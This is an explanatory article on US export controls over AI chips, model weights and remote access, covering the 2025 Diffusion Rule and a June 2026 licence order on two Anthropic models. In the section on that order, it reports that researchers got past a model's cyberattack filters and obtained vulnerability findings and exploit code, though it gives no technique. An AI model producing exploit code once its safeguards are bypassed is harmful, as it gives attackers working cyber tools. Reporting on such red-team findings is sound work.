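# Conditions for transferring AI systems onward to countries with adequate oversight

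## What onward transfer of an AI system means and how rules condition it

Onward transfer is any movement of an item, or of access to it, from its first recipient to another party or country. States have long set conditions on onward transfers of arms, nuclear material and hazardous waste, and data protection law does the same for personal data. Such conditions are recent for artificial intelligence, and most of the working examples come from American export controls. They are generally meant to allow transfers to countries that will keep a system secure and supervise its use, and to prevent transfers to other countries.

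For example, a developer in country A might train a model and license it to a hosting company in country B. The host runs the model in its own data centre and sells a customer in country C access to it. The customer's parent company is in country D, to which A's government would never have allowed a direct sale. Officials in A approved only the licence to the host, and everything after it is onward transfer.

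### What can move

The most obvious thing to transfer is a copy of the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever has a copy can run the model without the developer's help. Nobody can recall a copied file, so any condition on weights has to be enforced before the transfer. US export rules do not apply to weights that a developer has published for anyone to download, so they restrict onward transfer only for closed models.

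The host in B may also alter the weights before passing them on. It can fine-tune the model (train it further on new data) or quantize it (store the weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware). Either change produces a new file with much the same abilities, and a rule that covered only the original file would not apply to it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs most American export controls, anticipated this in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The weights provision in BIS's *Part 734*, the chapter on the scope of the regulations, covered fine-tuned and quantized versions of foreign-made models as well. BIS rescinded that provision in November 2026.

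The customer in C has remote access to the system. It sends requests to the data centre in B and gets answers back, but never receives any weights. For years American regulators did not regard this as an export. BIS (2009) advised a company that renting out computing capacity falls outside the rules, because the provider ships no commodity, software or technology to the user, and that the provider need not ask about a customer's nationality. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to software that customers use in the cloud without downloading it. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department ordered the AI developer Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving foreign persons access to two of its models. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes that reading of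 the law as novel.

A regulator can put conditions on access much more easily than on weights, because the provider can still switch off access if the recipient breaches a condition after the transfer. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes access to the most capable models as a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days, and presents this as a warning to countries that depend on foreign models.

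The chips that run the model are physical goods, and customs officers can at least count them. But their use can change without anything crossing a border, for example if the data centre in B starts to serve a company from D. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), which covers the November 2026 rule on remote access, explains that BIS still treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a transfer that needs authorisation.

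An engineer who worked on the model in A can take a job in D and bring along training methods that were never in the weights file. A buyer from D can also acquire the host company in B and gain control of its weights, chips and staff without moving any of them. Only a look-through rule, which judges a transfer by the ultimate owner, customer or beneficiary rather than the direct recipient, can catch such an acquisition. American chip controls use a headquarters test to do this, restricting sales to companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in certain countries, wherever the companies themselves operate.

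### The vocabulary of export control

If country A is the United States, an export is any shipment or transmission of an item out of the country, including uploading a controlled file to a server in B or mailing a hard drive there. If the host in B sends the file to C, that is a re-export, the movement of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country, as when the host sells its servers to another firm in B. The end user, in the definition reproduced by UALR (the University of Arkansas at Little Rock), is the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the item, not a forwarding agent or middleman.

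Controlled technology or source code can be exported without leaving the country. A release occurs when a foreign person learns the technology or source code by inspecting an item, or through conversation or writing. A release inside the United States is a "deemed export" to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a citizen of D reads controlled source code at the developer's office in A, the law therefore treats this as an export to D. Green-card holders are exempt because BIS does not count them as foreign persons.

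BIS grants licences on application, but a licence exception lets anyone who meets its conditions ship without applying. Under BIS's *Part 740*, the chapter on exceptions, an exporter who uses an exception certifies that it has met the conditions, and BIS can revise, suspend or revoke any exception without notice. Many duties depend on what the exporter knows. In law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials may infer knowledge from a person's wilful avoidance of the facts.

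According to BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country) of U.S.-origin items* (2015), an item of US origin remains subject to US export regulations no matter how many times its owners resell it. Two other rules extend those regulations to goods made abroad.

One test is the de minimis rule, which measures how much controlled American content a foreign product contains. For most destinations, the product is exempt under this test if that content is 25% or less of its value. For Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria, the limit is 10%. A foreign machine worth $1 million with $200,000 of controlled American parts would therefore be exempt under this test if shipped to Brazil, but not if shipped to Iran. Some items have no such allowance. The remote-access rule of November 2026 has no de minimis exception, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements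 On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes.

The other device, the foreign direct product rule, depends on how a product was made, not on what it contains. A foreign-made item can fall under US law if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. A chip made in Asia can therefore need an American licence even if it has never been in the United States. The Diffusion Rule extended this to advanced weights that a foreign developer trained on such chips. Even a developer in B with no American staff, investors or code would have needed American authorisation to send its own model to C.

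### Country Groups A:5 and D:5

Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, which exporters mainly use to find out whether a licence exception is available to them, as Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Difference Between the Various Country Lists in the EAR* explains. Two of the groups recur throughout AI policy.

Group A:5, which includes Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, is in effect an approved list, meaning that transfer to the countries on it is allowed without case-by-case permission or on easier terms. For example, a contract for certain military items loses nearly all licence exceptions if it includes $14 million or more of major equipment and the buyer is outside A:5. For a buyer inside the group, the threshold is $25 million.

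Group D:5 is a restricted list of the countries under a US arms embargo. It has 22 members, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to a TechCrunch count cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Chip rules usually add Macau by name. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups* lists Israel and Taiwan under both A and D headings because separate columns deal with separate concerns, such as missiles or nuclear technology, so the groups do not form a single ranking from trusted to distrusted. The State Department decides on arms embargoes for reasons of foreign policy, and a country's arrangements for supervising AI are not part of the definition of D:5.

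### Three designs

A rule on onward transfer can start from the country, from the supplier or from the recipient.

A country list is easy to apply and predictable, because the holder of an item can look up how the rules treat a destination before signing a contract. But the list is also coarse, since a careless host in an approved country gets the same terms as a careful one.

Retransfer consent gives the original supplier, or the supplier's government, the right to approve or refuse each later transfer. American re-export licensing works this way for items that need a licence. The condition stays attached to the item through any number of owners, unlike a list applied only at the first border. But the supplier depends on the holder to ask for consent. If BIS finds out that a re-exporter did not ask, it can fine the company or cut it off from American goods. A shipment of servers may leave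 records that reveal the transfer, but someone can copy a weights file in private and leave customs officers nothing to inspect.

The remaining design is to approve individual recipients or facilities. BIS has a programme of this type for "validated end users", companies that may receive specified items without separate licences after they pass a review by several government agencies and accept continuing obligations. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, the Diffusion Rule created two versions for data centres, with limits on computing power per company and per country. Under this design, a government can approve a well-run data centre and refuse a bad one nearby, and a good operator in a doubtful country can still qualify. But an approval is based on what reviewers found at the time, and owners, customers and security practices change afterwards, so the approving government has to keep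 checking.

Regulators often combine the three. The United Arab Emirates, for instance, is in one of the A columns, but BIS allows only named entities there to use License Exception STA, one of the main exceptions.

### Five ways around a rule

Pass-through means sending an item to a restricted destination by way of an approved one. For example, a trading company in B orders servers for its own office and ships them to D a week after they arrive. US law treats an export that merely transits a country as an export to the final destination, but this helps little if the exporter doesn't know the item will be sent on. According to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), BIS had seen Chinese entities use third countries to obtain or access restricted items by 2023, and it responded by requiring licences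 for more destinations. Transit countries can also impose controls, as Malaysia did in July 2025 when it began requiring permits for high-performance American AI chips, including those only passing through, according to The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments*.

Remote access requires no shipment. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes how Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips rented capacity on the same chips in data centres abroad, including some in Southeast Asia.

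Corporate restructuring changes the name or owner on the paperwork, as when a company on the Entity List, the American list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive controlled goods, buys through a new affiliate. Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) confirms that some companies have done this. BIS responded with a look-through rule covering any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed parties, but has suspended it until January 2027. The rule adds stakes together, so holdings of 30% and 20% by two listed parties are enough. According to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*, it does not automatically cover a company that a listed party controls through board seats while owning less than 50%.

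Buyers can exploit any exemption for small quantities by splitting a large order into smaller ones. The Diffusion Rule exempted orders of up to 26.9 million TPP for a single recipient. TPP, or total processing performance, is the US regulatory measure of a chip's computing power. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has a TPP of roughly 16,000, so the exemption covered about 1,700 of them. Under a limit like that, a buyer who wants 4,500 chips could set up three companies and have each order 1,500. Regulators can counter this by adding up the capacity of facilities that work together. The November 2026 rule counts capacity across "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

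Relabelling or modifying the item takes it outside the definition in the rule. A chip designer might tell the factory that an AI chip is an ordinary processor, or lower only the figure that the regulation measures. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added checks for the factories that make and package advanced chips. In 2023, BIS had replaced its test of a chip's connection speed with one of performance density. It also required advance notice for some chips just under the new limit, a "gray zone" that Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes. The equivalent for model weights is to fine-tune a controlled model and present the result as a new one.

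## The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule and its three groups of countries

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It was the first American regulation to control the spread of both AI chips and model weights by destination. Since October 2022, BIS had tried to keep even small numbers of advanced chips out of China and some other countries of concern. The new rule dealt mainly with large quantities going to the rest of the world. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) describes the rule as one of the administration's most ambitious economic and technology policies.

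In the preamble to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security justified the rule by arguing that any export of an advanced model, or of the means to produce one, raises the risk of theft or diversion, even if the buyer has been vetted and the country is an ally with strong export controls. Chinese companies had already bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where exporters needed no licence. The bureau worried more about model weights, because a thief can copy them and send them anywhere instantly.

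The same officials accepted that people outside the United States would benefit from AI only if foreign companies had chips and models, and that American developers might have to build data centres abroad to keep their lead. They therefore required a licence for every destination, with exceptions for the cases they considered safe. They also expected a staged release to leave time to study each generation of models and develop safety measures before the weights of the most capable models spread.

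### Who was in each group

The favoured group consisted of the United States and 18 allies and partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The Bureau of Industry and Security said that their governments had taken measures to prevent diversion of advanced technology, and that an "ecosystem" in these places would encourage companies to use advanced AI in the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies.

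Neither criterion concerns how a country supervises AI, for instance whether it tests models or can order a developer to withdraw one. The regulation names the countries but does not contain the criteria (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025, in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies). A government not on the list therefore had no legal test that it could try to meet.

The restricted group was Country Group D:5 plus Macau, for which BIS kept its existing near-ban on advanced chips. Because D:5 is a list of countries under arms embargoes, the group had some odd members. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, lists Cyprus, a European Union member, among them.

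The middle group contained every other country, including Israel, Singapore, several members of NATO and the EU, and countries that American officials regard as likely places for evasion. In Gibson Dunn's reading, American officials believed that none of these countries' governments had yet adopted controls on chips and computing power like those of the favoured countries. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the favoured group, so a local company could buy chips almost freely in Spain but not in Portugal.

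| Group | Advanced chips | Controlled model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured: the United States and 18 others | No licence needed for local companies that gave a certificate | No licence needed for companies based there, if they stored the weights securely |
| Middle: most of the world | Small orders without a licence, larger ones up to a national cap, more for approved data centres | Presumption of denial for companies based there |
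| Restricted: Country Group D:5 and Macau | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial, with no exception for storage there |

Throughout the rule, BIS set terms according to where a company was headquartered. The Paris office of an Indian company, for example, did not get the terms for France, because India was in the middle group.

### The control on model weights

BIS added an entry for model weights, 4E091, to its list of controlled goods and technology. The entry covered closed-weight models, whose developers have not published the weights, if training took 10²⁶ or more computational operations, including any later fine-tuning. BIS used the amount of computation as a proxy for ability. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, BIS did not believe that any existing model met these conditions in January 2025, but expected the most advanced ones to do so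 soon.

A closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations was still exempt from control if it was weaker than the best published model. BIS counted it as weaker if its training had used fewer operations than it would take to train a model that matched the best published one on widely used benchmarks. If that would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations, for example, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would be exempt. A developer who was unsure could ask BIS for a ruling.

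The threshold would therefore have risen whenever anyone, including a Chinese company, published a better model. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that US government evaluators judged GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. On that estimate, by mid-2026 the control would have covered little more than American closed models from the previous six months. This is sensible if the aim is to avoid restricting what anyone can already download, but it would also have let foreign developers determine how much the American control covered.

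The rule treated fine-tuned models differently depending on whether the original model was published or closed. A company that further trained a published model in private was exempt if the extra training stayed within 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher. The percentage mattered only for models that had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. A controlled closed model remained controlled after it was fine-tuned or quantized.

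BIS adapted the foreign direct product rule to cover weights trained abroad, treating the data centre as the plant, the chips as its major component and the weights as its product. Gibson Dunn pointed out that the rule would have covered nearly all large closed models, wherever they were trained, because nearly all advanced chips depend on American technology somewhere in their production. The firm also doubted that BIS could enforce the rule outside the United States, or that foreign developers would know about it and apply for licences.

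The licence requirement applied to every destination, including Britain and Canada. But a company based in a favoured country did not need a deemed export licence to let its permanent employees see the weights, so a British laboratory could employ an Indian engineer without one.

Companies could receive weights mainly through a new licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). It allowed companies based in favoured countries to hold the weights anywhere outside the restricted group if the facility met three sets of security conditions. A Japanese company could thus store an American model in its data centre in Brazil, but a Brazilian company could not store one even in Japan. BIS required certificates and reports for chips under the exception, but relied on the security conditions for weights.

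Those conditions, which AGORA reproduces in full, dealt with the building, the network and the staff:

- The data centre had to meet FedRAMP High, the American government's strictest standard for ordinary cloud services, plus some further controls, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The core server areas could have no windows. Guards had to patrol around the clock, unless the site had an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.
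- The operator had to keep weights on devices that held no other organisation's data, and to cap the rate at which data could leave through each connection to them. If the permitted rate would let someone extract the weights in six months or less, the connection could offer only a narrow set of functions, such as answering queries. For a file of one terabyte, this means any connection that carries more than about 63 kilobytes a second.
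- Staff with unescorted access had to pass vetting. Operators were to exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a restricted country, and to examine more closely anyone who had worked for a company based in one.

BIS gave operators until 15 January 2026 to comply with these conditions, and by then it had stopped enforcing the rule.

### Licence applications for weights

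A company outside the AIA exception could apply for a licence, but law firms gave their clients conflicting accounts of how BIS would decide. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* describes an unqualified presumption of denial. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) describes a presumption of approval for the favoured destinations and a presumption of denial for all others, as does a table by Gibson Dunn. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, which discusses chips and weights together, describes a presumption of approval for many countries up to a national cap.

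The regulatory text in AGORA matches none of these exactly. It sets a presumption of denial for end users headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, outside the favoured countries. It sets no presumption for companies based in favoured countries. The presumption of approval and the national caps are in a different paragraph, which covers only chips. The confusion may come from the provision on foreign-made weights, which refers readers to the paragraph on chips.

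In practice, whether a company could obtain a model's weights would mostly have depended on the exception. A company based in a favoured country could have used it without applying for a licence if its storage was secure. A company based elsewhere would probably have been refused a licence, however good its security was. It could still have used the model through an app or a programming interface, because the rule put no new restriction on that kind of access. A bank in Poland or Kenya, for example, could have kept sending queries to a model whose weights it could not obtain.

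### Chip caps and data-centre authorisations

For chips, the AIA exception covered companies both based and located in favoured countries. The buyer had to sign a certificate promising not to pass the chips to prohibited users or uses, not to pass them to a company based or located outside the favoured countries, and not to rent them to such a company for training a model large enough to fall under the weights control. BIS could authorise departures from these terms. A single certificate covered all later shipments, and the exporter had to send it to BIS only if the buyer's total reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

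Buyers in middle-group countries had three ways to get chips. One was an exemption for small orders, which let each buyer get about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. BIS counted purchases by all companies with the same ultimate parent together, so splitting an order to get around the limit would have worked only through companies with no visible common owner.

Above that amount, a buyer needed a licence, which BIS would approve by default until the country's total for 2025 to 2027 reached 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. BIS would refuse applications beyond that cap. The cap was the same for every country, so India had the same allocation as Malta. A government that gave the United States assurances could have its cap doubled, although the rule named no such country when it came out.

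Companies could get more chips by becoming validated end users. A company based outside the restricted group could apply for a national authorisation, which covered its data centres in one country. The limit under this authorisation rose from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027, or from about 40,000 H100s to about 320,000. According to Gibson Dunn, BIS set these limits about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

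The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) document *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that these chips did not count against the national cap. One approved company could therefore install more than six times as much computing power as all the unapproved buyers in the same country could get under licence. This gave companies a strong incentive to accept extensive supervision. An approved company had to meet the storage conditions, report its chips twice a year and give BIS a list of its customers. It also had to explain how it would prove that the chips had stayed in the approved country, for example by timing signals to secure servers nearby. It needed separate permission to transfer the chips to another company.

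BIS let companies based in favoured countries apply for a universal authorisation to build in any country outside the restricted group. The holder could place at most 25% of its total AI computing power outside the favoured countries, and at most 7% in any one country outside them. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States.

An operator with 100,000 identical chips must keep at least 75,000 in favoured countries, which leaves at most 25,000 for the rest of the world. No single middle-group country can have more than 7,000, so the operator needs at least four of these countries to place all 25,000. An American operator must also keep at least 50,000 chips in the United States, which count towards the 75,000.

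These percentages did not depend on security, so a data centre in Portugal counted towards the 7% however secure it was. Gibson Dunn found no precedent in American export regulations for such a rule about location, and compared it to the government's efforts to bring chip factories to the United States. The White House fact sheet that accompanied the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), states that the United States should not "offshore" AI and that the world's AI should run "on American rails". The rule therefore combined security conditions on recipients with an industrial policy that foreign governments could do nothing to satisfy.

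### Objections and replies

The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD argued that the rule's limits could push countries towards Chinese technology, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the rule had signalled to 120 nations that they might not be able to rely on the United States for AI.

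Defenders could point out that the rule required no licences for published models, access through programming interfaces or small chip orders. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the vast majority of AI technology to be unaffected. It also considered the national caps high enough for companies in the middle group to develop any model short of the frontier.

There is little direct evidence on who was right, because BIS never enforced the rule. By mid-2026, Chinese models accounted for about 61% of the text processed on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, according to National Law Review. Users chose those models while the rule was not in force, and the models' low prices and free downloads are enough to explain much of the choice. The figure supports the chipmakers' claim that customers have alternatives, at least for models, but it does not show that caps on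 chips would have driven customers away.

Governments in the middle group objected to their rank. Thomas Regnier, a spokesperson for the European Commission, said that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by making them second-tier, and that EU members were an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The division was particularly awkward inside the EU. Despite the single market, a Spanish company moving servers to its own office in Portugal would have needed a licence or another exception, because the move would have counted as a re-export.

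The Biden administration justified the rule by saying that chips were being diverted through countries without adequate controls. In its January 2025 announcement, BIS presented the rule as a response to "serious circumvention" that would also give partner governments more clarity. The Trump administration's later policy partly supports the concern about diversion. When it finally replaced the rule, it imposed new licence requirements on five middle-group countries because of the risk that chips sent there would be diverted. But these requirements were much narrower than caps on most of the world, and they do not explain why Portugal or Poland belonged in the same group as known transit points.

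In May 2025, under new leadership, BIS also called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The Biden White House had argued that the rule streamlined licensing for both large and small orders. BIS had also published its caps three years ahead so that companies could plan, but the conflicting law-firm summaries suggest that even specialists had trouble understanding the rest of the rule.

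### Non-enforcement and rescission

Companies were to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials not to apply it. Swanson (2025), in *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule*, lists the reasons BIS gave: unnecessary burdens on industry, tension with countries in the "second tier", and harm to American innovation.

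The rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations after the announcement. When the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the rule's legal status, the Commerce Department said that it had only begun to rescind the rule, which would stay in the Code until the process was complete. GAO accepted this but considered separately the instruction not to enforce it. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO found that this instruction was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress. BIS had not submitted the instruction.

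For the next year and a half, the rule was formally in force but nobody applied it. Miller & Chevalier (2026), another law firm, notes that BIS reminded exporters in May 2026 that the older licence requirements remained in effect, including those for companies based in China and other D:5 countries.

Meanwhile the Commerce Department tried to write a replacement. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes a February 2026 draft that sorted exports by the size of the planned cluster. The draft would have given quick approval to orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and required buyers of medium-sized clusters to accept on-site inspections by American officials. For clusters of 200,000 or more chips in one country, it would have required the host government to give security assurances and the operator to invest in AI infrastructure in the United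 States. The department withdrew the draft in March.

BIS formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, in the same document that introduced its controls on remote access to chips. According to The Vanguard USA, that document states that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". The rescission abolished the control-list entry for weights and several of the licence exceptions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS kept the worldwide reach of American law over advanced chips made abroad with American technology, as well as an exception that lets private companies receive chips for manufacturing or storage on the way to permitted customers.

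### What governs exports of weights now

The American control list no longer includes model weights. The provision that covered weights trained abroad on controlled chips is also gone, so a French developer can send its own model to Brazil without US permission.

Unpublished weights from an American developer are of US origin and therefore still subject to the general export regulations. Under those regulations, the developer usually needs a licence only if another provision restricts the recipient, the use or the country, as with a buyer on the Entity List, a foreign military-intelligence agency or a destination under a broad embargo. Recipients no longer have to meet the Diffusion Rule's detailed security requirements as a general condition.

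The government can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. According to National Law Review, that order never appeared in the Federal Register. Developers without such a letter have no published list of approved countries for model weights and no storage standard to meet before sending weights abroad.

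## The June 2026 licence order on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department required the American developer Anthropic to have a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The requirement lasted 18 days and did not use any list of countries.

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use, and automated filters blocked requests that might help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity, could use it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable's filters and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

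### The order and the shutdown

A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick told the company to apply for an individual licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The order covered deemed exports, so it also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

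Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company objected that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It argued that applying the same standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new releases.

The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the weakness was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the technique made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own older Claude Haiku 4.5, and found all eight could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, attackers could get almost everything the order kept from them by using other models, although Anthropic had an obvious interest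 in that result.

On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

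### The two legal grounds

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which BIS sends privately to tell a company that it needs a licence. BIS had regularly sent such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the tool familiar but the breadth of this order unprecedented.

One legal ground for the order was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The statute also provides for interagency review and public notice when the department identifies such technologies. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, four House members from both parties asked whether the department had followed that process.

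The other ground was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick described this risk to Anthropic. But he also required a licence for Canadians and Japanese, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using the regulation that way. The regulation's list of countries would be pointless if officials could justify the requirement for Canadians by arguing that a user in Canada might pass access on to China. The same argument would justify a worldwide licence requirement for almost any sensitive product.

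### Whether access is an export

The Diffusion Rule had controlled model weights, but Lutnick named the models themselves as the controlled items, which Mayer Brown believes the department had never done. American law defines controlled "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify any item for which Fable or Mythos was needed.

He also treated access over the internet as an export, although BIS's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had led cloud companies to believe it was not. All three opinions were still on BIS's website at the end of June.

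Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that the order fits the regulations poorly. A deemed export requires a release of technology or source code, and BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release. A Fable user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the weights, architecture or source code.

The government could respond that users can copy a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The *Review* compares distillation to the reverse engineering of object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Engineers can, with much effort, recover source code from object code, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. This is a good argument about the existing text,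 although distillation may still be a reason to change it.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests that some of a model's answers could count as technology, for example if they contain information needed to build controlled hacking tools. This alternative theory avoids the problem of release, because a user who reads such an answer has clearly received it. But it would support a control only on particular answers, and Lutnick restricted all use of the models.

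The export rules apply most easily to the weights, which never left Anthropic's servers. The legal case was therefore strongest against its foreign employees who worked with the weights, and Rozenshtein points out that the government might need some of them to fix the flaw.

Congress was already considering the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026 and which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as evidence that BIS does not yet have this power, although legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt. WilmerHale adds that BIS itself had pressed for the bill, apparently because it thought the statute had to change. The bill had still not become law in mid-November, when BIS asserted similar authority over rented computing power.

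No court has decided whether the department had the authority to issue the order. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access to Fable 5. It argued that the order exceeded the department's statutory authority and asked the federal court in Washington to set it aside, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. Anthropic was not a party to the suit. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Legion dropped the case in early July, days after Lutnick withdrew the controls. Without a ruling, the department can still claim the same authority over another developer.

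### A control with no country test

The order favoured no foreign country, so there was no approved destination from which access could be passed on to another country. A reseller in Britain could not lawfully receive access to Fable 5, so it had no access to resell to a customer in China. A Chinese buyer would have gained nothing by setting up a subsidiary in Singapore or buying a company in France.

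On paper, a Chinese company could still have used the models through a subsidiary in the United States. The regulations classify a company as foreign or American by where it is incorporated, so a subsidiary incorporated in Delaware would not have counted as a foreign person. If Anthropic had kept the models running for Americans, the subsidiary's American staff could have used them and sent the results to Beijing. The headquarters test in the chip rules is meant to cover this kind of arrangement.

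The order cut off users it was not aimed at. British users lost access just as Chinese users did, even though the British government's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. The order did not cover American users, who lost the models only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American.

A test based on the user's location would probably have done less damage. A provider can estimate location quickly from network addresses and billing details, whereas proving citizenship requires documents that few services collect. But users can disguise their location, and the test would not have covered foreign nationals inside the United States. Lutnick's order was stricter as written, and Anthropic could obey it at short notice only by shutting the models down.

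### Exemptions by named partner

Lutnick first relaxed the order for organisations named in an annex to his letter of 26 June, not for allied countries. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that there were more than 100 of these organisations, all American, including large companies and government agencies.

The exemption covered each listed organisation's foreign employees, and the wording quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) does not restrict their nationality. A Chinese citizen who worked for a listed company could therefore use Mythos 5, while the British government could not. Access under the exemption depended on a person's employer, whereas the order two weeks earlier had been based on nationality.

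The US government approved recipients individually, as in BIS's programme for validated end users, but with much less procedure. A data-centre company can read the conditions for validated status and apply for it, but De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that nobody has published the criteria for choosing the organisations with approved access. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time. A foreign government that wanted access for its hospitals or banks had no standard of security or oversight to meet.

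There was some reason to look at individual partners. Semafor reports that American officials worried about an earlier Mythos partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. The Diffusion Rule had placed South Korea in its favoured group, so a list of trusted countries would not by itself have excluded that company.

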